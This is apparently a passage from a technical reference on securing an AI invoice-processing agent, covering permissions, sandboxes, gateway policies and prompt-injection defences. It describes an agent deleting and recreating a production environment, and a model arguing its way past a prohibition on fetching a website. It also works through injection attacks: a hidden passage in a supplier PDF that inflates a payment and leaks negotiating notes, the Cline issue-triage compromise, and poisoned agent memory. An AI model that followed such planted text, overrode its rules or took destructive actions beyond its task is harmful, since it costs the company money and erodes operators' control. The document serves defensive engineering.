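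These tests find configuration mistakes but reveal little about undiscovered flaws in the virtualisation software, which only the provider can look for properly. Configuration also changes most often, so the team should repeat the tests after every change to the container, the network rules or the platform version. The team should also run them once a month, because a provider can change a default even when the customer changes nothing.

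## Granting identities, permissions and connectors

A sandbox limits what code can reach on its own, but not what the agent does with access the company has given it. If the mail connector can write to any address, an agent in a perfectly sealed microVM can still email one supplier's prices to another. If the agent's account is allowed to release payments, the accounting system will release them when the agent requests it. The possible damage therefore depends heavily on which accounts the agent uses and what those accounts are allowed to do.

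### Three identities in one run

An invoice run involves three parties with very different rights.

| Identity | In the invoice run | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever caused the event | The supplier who sent the email | Write to the invoice address |
| The agent's workload identity | The function app's managed identity | Whatever the team has granted it |
| Whoever authorised the connector | The employee who signed in to Outlook | Whatever that employee may do in Outlook |

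The purchase order system receives its request from the managed identity, and by default that request doesn't include a record of which supplier's email led to it. Requests to the mail service come from the employee's account. If a clerk connects her own work account, the agent may get access to her whole mailbox, including messages about salaries, and the replies to suppliers go out under her name. The connection may also fail when she leaves the company. An account that exists only for the invoice mailbox avoids these problems.

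In the Azure runtime, the `auth.client_id` setting selects the managed identity that calls the connector's MCP server. An access review should list the right to call this server as mailbox access, even though it looks like a technical permission between two Azure services.

### The confused deputy problem

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights to do something for a caller who lacks them. Suppose a supplier asks the agent to confirm the price on order 10483, which belongs to a competitor. The agent looks up the order and replies with the price. Every permission check succeeds, because the agent's managed identity may read all orders and its mail account may send replies, but no check tests whether the order belongs to the supplier.

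The problem is much older than language models, and the AWS Security Blog lists it among the known risks that carry over to agents. Agents make it harder to control because a caller's text can suggest any combination of their tools.

Employees can cause the same problem. The Azure runtime's optional chat interface accepts a function key, which doesn't identify the caller. A developer who has the key but no rights in the accounting system could ask the agent to file a draft payment, and the accounting system would receive only the agent's identity.

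The same confusion can occur on AgentCore, where the customer must match sessions to users. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* describes an application that calls the agent under one role for all its users. If the application accepts session identifiers from the client, a logged-in user can submit another user's identifier and enter that user's session. The application should keep its own record of who owns each session and never take the identifier from the client.

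For high-security services, AWS recommends a separate calling account for each user or group of users. The platform checks whether an account has permission to call the agent, but not whether it has permission to use a particular session, so separate accounts seem to keep customers apart only if each account is allowed to call a different deployment of the agent.

AgentCore also accepts a user identifier in a request header, but it treats the identifier as plain text and does not verify it. AWS prefers a signed token from the company's identity provider, because AgentCore can check who issued the token and whether it has expired.

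For the invoice agent, the solution is a lookup tool that adds the supplier's identifier itself. The program takes the identifier from the event, and the query returns only that supplier's orders, so a lookup of order 10483 finds nothing. The sender may still have faked their address, so the reply should go to the address in the supplier record. An impostor posing as the competitor then does not receive the answer.

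### Delegated and autonomous credentials

Under the OAuth standard, a service issues tokens that let a program act without a password. In one procedure, the authorization code grant, a person signs in and approves the access, and the token represents that person. AWS recommends this when an agent acts for a particular user (delegated credentials). In another, the client credentials grant, the program authenticates as itself, which AWS recommends when the agent works independently (autonomous credentials).

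Let *A* be the set of actions that the agent's identity may perform and *U* the set that the user may perform. If the systems behind the agent check both, a delegated call can do only what is in both sets:

*A* ∩ *U*

In an example on the AWS Security Blog, one agent serves two departments. Sales may see contracts and pricing strategies, and Finance may see invoices and payment records. The agent needs access to all of this, but each employee gets only their own department's data.

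AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* describes how this works on AgentCore:

1. The agent passes on the token that the user received when signing in to the application.
2. AgentCore Identity, the platform's identity service, verifies it and returns a new token that names both the agent and the user.
3. The systems that the agent calls use both names to decide what to allow.

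The agent never takes over the user's own account. AgentCore keeps tokens for outside services in a vault, separately for each agent and user.

A timer-started run has no user and so no *U*, which means the agent may do everything in *A*. A supplier triggers an invoice run but has no rights in the company's systems, so *A* ∩ *U* would be empty and the agent could not even look up an order. In both cases, all the limits must come from the agent's own permissions and from checks tied to the event, such as the supplier's identifier in the lookup.

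AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* recommends giving the agent's role no more privileges than the users who can invoke it. That is a good rule for an assistant that employees chat with, but the invoice agent can't follow it, because the mailbox function that starts the agent needs permission to write to one queue, while the agent has to file payments. An agent of this kind always has more rights than its caller, so its tools need their own checks.

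Because no user is present during an unattended run, a team could store a finance manager's token and use it every night. The agent would then have all the manager's rights, and the logs would attribute its actions to her. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns against a similar shortcut, in which the agent assumes a user's role. The Outlook connection in the Azure runtime has some of the same weakness, since unattended runs use access that a person granted earlier. That is another reason to connect a dedicated account.

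### The Kiro disruption

Amazon and the press disagree about a December 2025 AWS outage involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers let Kiro change a system, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

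A Reuters report in The Standard attributes the main claims to the Financial Times, so it does not independently confirm them. It adds a direct reply from AWS.

Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the incident briefly interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, a service for analysing AWS bills, in one of 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It also says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

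The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon calls the claim that another event affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, several Amazon employees confirmed an incident involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer, and Amazon said it did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both accounts could be true if the incident happened in an internal system.

Amazon does not mention the deletion or the 13 hours in its statement, so those details come only from the newspaper's unnamed sources. But in both accounts, somebody had broader permissions than necessary. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but most people never use most of their permissions, while an agent searching for a fix may try any action its role allows. Amazon also points out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but nobody is available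 to give that authorisation when an email triggers an agent at night.

### What the defaults allow

An agent in the Azure runtime inherits every tool, skill and MCP server that its file does not exclude. The file can exclude only whole MCP servers, not individual tools within them. Exclusion is a weak control because anything added later is allowed by default. If a colleague adds a tool for changing suppliers' bank details to the same app, the invoice agent gets it at the next deployment unless somebody excludes it.

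Excluding a tool leaves the underlying permission in place. Microsoft's settings let developers choose a managed identity for each feature, such as the sandbox or an MCP server, but not for each agent. Agents in the same app therefore generally share identities, so agents that need different permissions belong in separate apps.

The managed identity needs two roles, Session Executor and Contributor, on the session pool that runs generated Python. Contributor is Azure's general role for managing a resource, which includes changing its settings and deleting it, so an intruder who controlled the function app could probably open the pool's sessions to the internet. The team should assign both roles only on this pool, not on the resource group that contains the company's other systems.

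If the app's settings contain an Azure OpenAI API key, the runtime defaults to that key instead of the managed identity. A key left over from an early test could go unnoticed and stay in use for years.

One advantage of Foundry hosted agents is that the platform automatically creates an identity for the agent, according to Microsoft's *What's New in Hosted Agents in Foundry Agent Service* (2026). Microsoft's deployment tools also configure access roles, so the team should check which roles the tools assigned.

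AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore creates roles automatically, and AWS promises in its documentation that "one command creates everything you need". Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, examined the resulting permissions and reported them to AWS in November 2025. The role covered every AgentCore agent and container image in the customer's account. An agent with this role could read other agents' memories, download their program files, run code under the roles of other code interpreters, and start other agents. An intruder who compromised any one agent could therefore reach all the others in the account.

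AWS responded by warning in its documentation that the roles are for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system". Unit 42 does not report any change to the roles, so teams that used the toolkit should replace them. Palo Alto Networks sells products for this kind of problem, but AWS's statement confirms the main finding.

Even a carefully written role is available to all code in an AgentCore microVM, including code the model has just written. Restricting the network mode does not change this. The same applies to a Code Interpreter if the team gives it a role. The invoice code needs no AWS services when the program delivers the attachment directly, so its interpreter does not need a role.

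With AgentCore's Instances option, several agents can share one machine, and any code on that machine can read every agent's credentials. Each agent effectively has the combined permissions of the group. AWS advises against running agents in the same session if they need different permissions.

### One identity per agent and a short list of tools

Each agent should have its own identity, not shared with any other agent or person. On AWS, this identity is a role. AWS suggests naming roles in a pattern such as `agent-role-<agent-name>` and setting an organisation-wide rule that prevents agents from assuming roles meant for people. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* adds a permission boundary, which limits what the role can do even if somebody later gives it a broader policy.

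Separate identities stop one agent from using another's rights and help investigators find out which agent did what, but they don't prevent an agent from misusing its own rights.

The team should choose the agent's tools just as deliberately. Because the Azure runtime adds every tool and server it finds in `tools/` and `mcp.json`, the team can keep an approved list with the project and have the deployment fail if either contains anything else. The team should also check which operations each MCP server offers. A general mail server may include forwarding and deletion, which the invoice agent doesn't need.

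### Limits on arguments

A tool argument is safest when the model cannot supply it. A general `send_email` tool takes a recipient, a subject and a text from the model. A `reply_to_supplier` tool can take only the text, while the program fills in the recipient from the supplier record. The payment tool can take the order number and the amount from the model, while the program fills in the bank account from the same record.

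Somebody has to check those two values. The tool's own code can do so, but a check outside the agent's environment still works if an attacker takes over the agent. AWS offers such checks in AgentCore Gateway, a service that sits between agents and their tools. As AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains, the gateway evaluates each request against the customer's rules before it allows the call. The rules use Cedar, AWS's policy language. A rule for the invoice agent could look like this:

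```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Accounting___draft_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when {
  context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 1000000
};
```

It permits draft payments of up to €10,000, provided the tool handles only euros. The amount is in cents because whole numbers are simpler to compare in Cedar than decimals. The engine denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it.

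The lower limit matters too, because a negative amount is also below €10,000. These details are easy to get wrong. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to allow refunds of $500 or less, but its rule requires an amount below 500, so it rejects a refund of exactly $500. The rule also has no lower limit. The team should test values on both sides of every limit, especially if it uses AWS's feature that generates rules from plain English.

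Text conditions need similar tests. Cedar matches text only with wildcards, not regular expressions. An example in the AWS toolkit documentation allows transfers for users whose token contains `payment:process` anywhere in its list of permissions. That condition would also accept a permission called `payment:process-test`, if the company had one.

A limit per call does not limit the total. Twenty drafts of €9,000 would each pass the rule but add up to €180,000. The accounting system should also reject any draft that exceeds the open balance of its purchase order. This check is better than a fixed limit because it gets stricter as the company pays for the order.

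A rule can also depend on an earlier call. In another example from AWS, an agent may transfer money only to the account that an earlier lookup returned. A similar rule could let the invoice agent pay only for an order it has already retrieved. However, a separate AWS page says that rules can use only the current call's input, so the team should test this feature before relying on it.

None of these checks can confirm that the amount is correct. If the model misreads €1,020 as €1,200 and the order has enough money left, the payment passes.

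### Gateways that the agent cannot bypass

A gateway protects a tool only if there is no other route to it. If the agent's role can also call the accounting system directly, so can any code in the agent's microVM, and the amount limit no longer applies. The accounting system should accept payment requests only from the gateway's identity. To test this, an operator can send a harmless request from the agent's environment directly to the accounting system, which should reject it.

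AWS suggests putting a gateway in front of the agent to control who may start runs, but warns that callers who can reach the agent directly bypass the gateway's rules. A policy on the agent that accepts calls only from the gateway prevents this.

A gateway can also be in place without blocking anything. AgentCore has a log-only mode that records what the rules would have decided but doesn't enforce them. It can be set for the gateway's whole policy engine or for individual rules. This mode is useful during the first weeks, but somebody has to turn on enforcement afterwards. A request for €10,000.01, which should fail, will show whether enforcement is on.

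Each gateway uses one execution role for all its tools. If the invoice agent and a personnel agent share a gateway, that role needs access to both payments and staff records, and a mistake in the rules could give either agent access to both. A separate gateway for payments requires some extra administration but limits what its role can access.

### Short-lived credentials and proxies

Temporary credentials are less useful to someone who steals them. AWS recommends a lifetime of 15 to 60 minutes, and the program that requests the credentials can add a session policy to limit them to one task. For example, before each run, the program could request credentials that open only the folder with the current supplier's documents.

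Even a credential that expires after 15 minutes lasts about 27 times as long as a 33-second invoice run, and expiry doesn't stop code that is still in the microVM and can request new credentials. Narrow credentials also don't restrict that code if the execution role is broad or can assume a broader role. A program outside the microVM should therefore issue the credentials, and the execution role should have almost no permissions of its own.

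AWS can also restrict credentials to the company's private network with a condition called `aws:SourceVpc`, so a copy won't work anywhere else. The condition does not restrict code already running inside that network.

A credential proxy adds the credential outside the sandbox, so code inside can't steal it but can still misuse it through the proxy. In Cloudflare's example, the proxy adds a token to every request for an internal code server. Code in the sandbox could delete a repository if the token allowed it. A proxy for the invoice agent should check the operation and the address before adding the credential, or use a token that permits only the necessary operation.

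### The invoice agent's permission table

A hurried team would probably grant whatever permissions make the first test succeed. The table compares those grants with scoped ones for the Azure design.

| Access to | Hurried version | Scoped version | Actions that disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | A clerk's own account with all mail tools | A dedicated account, one tool that reads the current email and one that replies to the address in the supplier record | Reading private mail, forwarding, deleting, writing to strangers |
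| Code sandbox | Contributor on the whole resource group | The two required roles on one session pool | Changing or deleting storage, databases and other apps |
| Purchase orders | Read and write access to the database | A lookup of the current supplier's open orders | Seeing other suppliers' prices, changing orders |
| Supplier records | Read and write access | Read access for the program, no tool for the model | Changing bank details or addresses |
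| Payments | The same role as an accounts clerk | Creating drafts up to the order's open balance and €10,000 | Releasing, editing or deleting payments, paying a new bank account |
| Language model | An API key for the whole service | A managed identity that may call one model | Using other models, using a copied key elsewhere |
| Other tools in the app | All of them, by inheritance | None, because the agent has its own app | Whatever those tools do |

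Both versions process a normal invoice the same way, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish them. The team also has to try the actions in the last column under the agent's identity in a staging environment and confirm that each one fails.

Some of these actions are unavailable only to the model. The two narrow mail tools are Python code in the function app, and the app's identity can still call the connector behind them. An attacker who took over the app could use every operation the connector offers on the invoice mailbox. The payment limits are stronger because the accounting system enforces them, even if the app is compromised. The team should set limits in the receiving system where that system can enforce them, and use tool code for the rest.

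The scoped agent can still make mistakes within its permissions. It can draft the wrong amount, up to the order's balance, match an invoice to the wrong order from the same supplier, or send that supplier an incorrect confirmation. A person who releases the drafts may catch the first two mistakes.

The team also has to maintain the table. Suppose a credit note arrives, the agent tries to change an existing draft, and the accounting system blocks the change. The quick fix is to give the agent the clerk's role again, but that also lets it release payments. AWS describes this pattern, in which a team expands permissions after each access error without asking whether the agent should have tried the action. Here the team could add a tool that can lower a draft's amount but never raise it, or send credit notes to a person.

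AWS recommends reviewing permissions every quarter. Its Access Analyzer can propose a smaller policy based on the permissions an agent has used. This policy is a useful start, but it may omit permissions needed for a legitimate yearly task, and it will allow anything the agent did regularly but should not have done.

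## Limiting what a hostile message can make the agent do

Narrow permissions limit the invoice agent to a few actions, but a stranger's email can still influence which of them it takes. In a prompt injection, the model follows an instruction in its input that the agent's operator never gave. Any agent that outsiders can start faces this risk, whether they send it an email, open an issue on a public software project or upload a file to a watched folder.

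Database developers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a customer's name never runs as a command. A language model has no such separation. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the software developer Simon Willison's explanation that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Training teaches the model to give an operator's instructions more weight than a stranger's email, which usually works, but nothing enforces that priority.

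Telling the model to ignore instructions in emails doesn't guarantee that it will, because models sometimes break rules in their instructions even without an attacker. While monitoring its internal use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that a near-final version had fetched a website with a command that its instructions clearly prohibited. The model's reasoning included the rule, followed by an argument that it did not apply.

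### A hostile invoice, stage by stage

Suppose a supplier has delivered goods worth €1,020 on an order with an open balance of €1,200. The PDF lists the goods correctly, but it also contains instructions, barely visible to a person, for the agent to treat the whole balance as due and quote the order's internal notes in its reply. One note records that the company would accept an 8% price increase. The agent has the scoped permissions from the previous section.

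| Component | What it does | Why its checks pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox function | Queues the email | The sender is on the supplier list and there is an attachment |
| Python sandbox | Extracts all the text, including the hidden passage | The code reads one file and sends nothing out |
| Order lookup | Returns the order with its notes | The order belongs to this supplier |
| Model | Follows the passage as if it were part of the task | Nothing checks where an instruction came from |
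| Payment tool | Drafts a payment of €1,200 | The amount is within the open balance and below €10,000 |
| Mail tool | Sends the notes to the supplier | The address is the one in the supplier record |

The run ends normally, with no error in the logs. The company now has a draft payment that is €180 too high, and the supplier knows the company's negotiating position. "The agent already has the permissions it needs," a researcher at the security vendor Ox Security told Infosecurity Magazine (*Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 2026).

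The narrow permissions did reduce the damage. Under the hurried permissions, the same passage could have made the agent look up other suppliers' prices and send them to any address. The team can reduce the damage further by removing the notes from the lookup's output, since the agent doesn't need them to check an invoice.

### Why the combination of capabilities matters

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The invoice agent has all three because it can access purchase orders, reads suppliers' emails and replies to them.

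A hostile message can make an agent leak private data only if the agent reads text from outsiders, has access to the data, and can send it out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak. The last is easy to misjudge, because a web request or a shared file can carry data out just as an email can.

Willison's formulation is about stolen data, so it doesn't cover the inflated payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which uses an email assistant as its example, covers both. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

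- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. The invoice agent follows this only in part, because a person releases each payment but nobody approves the replies.

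The rule is a good first check of a design, but an agent with only two of the three properties is not automatically safe. A diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair of properties "Safe", which seems too generous. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change records may still fill a database with false entries, even if it can't access anything confidential. The rule as worded is meant only to avoid the most serious consequences. Applying it also requires knowing everything the agent can reach, which is harder than it sounds.

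### The Cline issue-triage agent

The maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, learned this from an agent that sorted incoming bug reports, according to their account in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). In December 2025, they set up a workflow in which Claude automatically analysed each new GitHub issue. Any GitHub user could start a run by opening an issue, and the agent could execute shell commands.

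The triage agent's listed permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. However, it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the nightly job that released new versions of Cline and held the publishing credentials. Somebody who took control of the agent through the text of an issue could use the cache to reach the release job and its credentials. Judged by its permissions alone, the agent arguably had only two of Meta's three properties, but the cache supplied the third.

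The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline's maintainers did nothing until he published it on 9 February. They then removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials. However, they deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version. The management page they checked showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

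On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish a version of Cline that installed an extra program. The program was legitimate, and the maintainers replaced the version after about eight hours, so the harm was small. Rizwan explains how the workflow exposed the token but does not trace the theft.

Cline removed the triage agent. Any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache, and the project has replaced its long-lived npm tokens with proofs of identity tied to each release. The maintainers now also test whether revoked credentials have stopped working, a check other teams could easily copy.

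### How often attacks succeed

The most detailed recent figures come from the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's 2026 report on its safety tests of the model. Most of these tests use adaptive attackers, who improve their messages based on how models respond. The table gives the results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | With added safeguards |
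|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18%, in 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25%, in 1 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0%, in 0 of 129 |

In the first two rows, the added safeguards are probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. For the browser, Anthropic used its "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second check that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

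These are large improvements over Opus 4.8, the previous model in the series, which followed 7.03% of the attacks in the coding test and 31.5% in the browser test without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the zero result for browsers to support its headline, but also mentions OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

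If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, finding no successful attacks would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of scenarios, because 0.977¹²⁹ is about 0.05. A team that calls the model from its own function app may not get the safeguards of Anthropic's products, so it is safer to plan with the figures without safeguards unless the provider confirms that the safeguards apply.

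Anthropic also reports results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with model developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, so it would be useful for someone independent to repeat it, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

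Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, shows the model matching or beating Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the card reports. A team processing invoices may prefer the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, which largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in coding and computer-use tests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Haiku 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but mostly in tasks that involve operating a screen, which the invoice agent never does.

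A more capable model is not always harder to manipulate. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. The team should look up the attack success rate for its exact model in the setting closest to its own, and check again whenever it changes the model.

### What repetition does to a small risk

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

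1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 200, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

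Opus 5 shows the same pattern. In the coding test, if every scenario had the same 0.56% attack success rate, about 27 of the 40 would be expected to have at least one success, but only 13 did. In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attacks succeeded. An average of 0.5% can therefore come from an agent that almost always resists or from one that gives in about once in 13 attempts in a particular scenario.

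A company can't tell from a vendor's average which of these it has. The team can test its own agent in staging with emails that ask for something harmless, such as a made-up word in the reply. If such emails succeeded 0.5% of the time, 600 runs in a row without a success would happen only about 5% of the time. A streak that long would therefore support a claim that the rate is below 0.5% for these particular emails, but not for emails that a determined attacker keeps adapting.

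Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection with each attempt. An event-started agent loses some of this protection. Sending email is free, and an attacker can email 200 companies once each instead of emailing one company 200 times. The company's queue may also restart a failed run, for up to five runs in all, and the model reads the hostile text afresh each time. At a risk of 0.5% per run, five runs bring the total risk to about 2.5%.

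### What training and filters can do

Training and filters make hostile messages less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that any particular one will fail. Even the amount of training is a poor indicator of how well a model resists attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, and retrained it on the attacks that worked.

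One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then tested the models retrained on each collection against new attacks on 40 tasks with known weaknesses. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 tasks against the model trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other. The sample is small, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups tested. The researchers suspect that attack tools keep rewording a few tricks, so thousands of attacks may cover only a handful of weaknesses. A vendor's claim to have tested its agent against thousands of attacks means little unless the vendor also reports how different they were.

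The researchers' system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request before taking it. After this training, standard attacks on AgentDojo, a public collection of everyday agent tasks, worked less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept adapting for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. Without an attack, the trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks, compared with 61.86% before training, so it had not become too cautious to be useful.

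Filters can interfere more with the agent's legitimate work. PromptGuard, a detection tool, removes any document it flags as suspicious, along with the data the agent needed from it. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more than PIPETTE did, but the agent finished the user's real task only 16.19% of the time. For the invoice agent, a blocked document should therefore go to a person with the reason attached. If the filter silently discarded it, a legitimate bill would go unpaid, whether the filter had caught an attempted fraud or raised a false alarm.

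### Defences that hold even when the model gives in

Other defences assume that some attacks will fool the model, and limit what those attacks can do. Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make this the central principle of their 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the system around it should prevent that text from triggering any consequential action. An agent restricted in this way cannot do everything a general-purpose agent could.

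| Defence | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nothing for a single message | The model follows a new kind of attack | Little, if done well |
| Filter | Nothing for a single message | The filter misses an attack | Lost legitimate messages |
| Reader without tools | Hostile text cannot call a tool | The reader returns false values | Only the expected fields get through |
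| Fixed plan | Hostile text cannot add or reorder actions | Planned actions receive false values | The run cannot adapt to surprises |
| Data-flow tracking | Values reach only the arguments that the rules allow | The rules allow too much | Rules to write, and some unfinished tasks |
| Human approval | Nothing happens until a person agrees | The person agrees to a mistake | Time and attention |

The simplest of these for invoices is to separate the part that reads from the part that acts. One model call receives the email and the document, has no tools, and returns an invoice number, an order number and an amount. Code checks the format of each field, and the rest of the process never sees the original text. Hostile text can still change the amount, but it can't make the model look up an order or send an email.

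The separation fails if free text gets through, because a field called "comments" could carry the hostile passage to a second model that has tools. If the acting part needs to know about something unusual, the reading model can choose from a fixed list, such as "credit note" or "page missing", and a person can read the rest.

The reply to the supplier needs the same restriction, so a model that has seen both the hostile email and the order should not write it as free text. Code can instead send one of four prepared messages, for instance that the company has received the invoice or needs a document. The choice among four messages conveys at most two bits of information, far too little to reveal the internal notes. Suppliers will find these replies somewhat impersonal, but that seems an acceptable drawback.

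With a fixed plan, the model chooses its sequence of actions before it reads anything from outside. Microsoft's Dynamic Workflows, described at the start of this reference, can work this way if the planning model hasn't yet seen the email. That condition is easy to meet for the invoice agent because its queue message contains only an identifier. The plan always includes one payment and one reply, so a hostile passage can't add a second payment, though it can still influence the amount of the first.

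Data-flow tracking deals with the values themselves. CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, works roughly as follows:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task.
2. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from emails and documents.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
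4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with the operator's rules and stops any call that breaks them.

For invoices, one rule could say that a recipient's address may come only from the supplier record, and another that nothing from an order's notes may appear in an email. CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without them, a modest loss for protection that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions a related Microsoft system, FIDES, as a deterministic defence against hidden instructions.

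No rule about data flow can protect the amount, though, because it has to pass from the supplier's document to the payment for the company to pay what suppliers ask for. The company needs independent evidence to check the amount against. If the warehouse has recorded the delivery, code can multiply the delivered quantities by the agreed prices and compare the result with the invoice. In the example, the result is €1,020, so the draft for €1,200 goes to a person.

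### When human approval works

Human approval is a strong defence in principle, because a manipulated model can't approve its own request, but it depends on reviewers still reading carefully after many routine requests. Suppose one invoice in 2,000 is hostile and the company receives 200 a month. The person who releases the payments would see a hostile one about every ten months, after about 2,000 correct ones. Approving so many correct invoices could easily train them to click "approve" without reading.

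Browser warnings provide some evidence that how much care people take over a decision depends on how, and how often, software asks them to make it. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to users of Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption certificate, but only 33% of Firefox's. The two groups of users may have differed, and approving a payment is a different decision from opening a web page.

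One answer is to ask people less often. In 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in Claude Code, its coding agent, as Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. In this mode, routine decisions go to automatic checks. For the invoice agent, ordinary code can do most of the checking by comparing each draft with the order and the delivery. If 190 of the 200 month-end invoices match exactly, the reviewer has time to examine the other ten carefully. The company can still require a person to release the matching ones, perhaps as a batch, but it should not rely on that approval to catch fraud.

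The reviewer also needs the right material:

- **The original document.** A summary such as "amount agrees with order" comes from the same model that the hostile text may have manipulated. Code should show the PDF next to the order and the delivery record.
- **The exact action.** The screen should show the final amount and account, and the system should carry out precisely what the person approved. If anything changes afterwards, the approval no longer applies.
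- **An easy way to say no.** If a rejection requires a long form and an approval takes one click, people will approve doubtful cases.
- **Time.** An agent that has saved its state can wait until Monday. A request that demands an answer within ten minutes on a Friday evening will mostly get a yes.

A company can measure whether its reviewers pay attention by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts each month and having code block their release even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers approve three out of ten, they are catching about 70% of obvious mistakes, and probably a smaller share of subtle ones.

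### Hostile text that stays in memory

The attacks described so far each last for one run. Many agents keep notes or conversation history between runs, and hostile text can end up there. Suppose an email contains an instruction to remember that a certain supplier's invoices need no quantity check. The agent saves the note but otherwise runs normally and drafts the correct payment. Next month, the model reads the note among the agent's own records, without the suspicious email around it, so there is even less to indicate that it is hostile.

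If an attacker sends 200 messages and each has a 0.5% chance of success, one run is affected on average. If the first success stays in memory and influences every later run, the average rises to about 74 runs. In practice, a note in memory won't influence every later run, but the difference shows why a permanent note deserves more suspicion than a single bad reply.

The safest memory for the invoice agent is very small. Each email can start a new session, and code can keep the list of handled invoices, with fixed fields and no sentences written by the model. If the agent really does need notes about suppliers, a few measures limit the damage:

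- Code stores the identifier of the source email with each note, so that an operator can find and delete everything that came from a hostile message.
- Notes about one supplier are available only in that supplier's runs.
- Notes expire after a few months unless a person confirms them.
- No note can switch off a check. Rules such as "verify the quantity" belong in code.

A paused run keeps its history, including any hostile text. An agent that asks for a missing document on Monday and resumes on Thursday still has Monday's conversation, and durable execution also replays the model's manipulated replies. After an attack, the operator therefore has to find the waiting runs that read the message, cancel them and start again from clean data.

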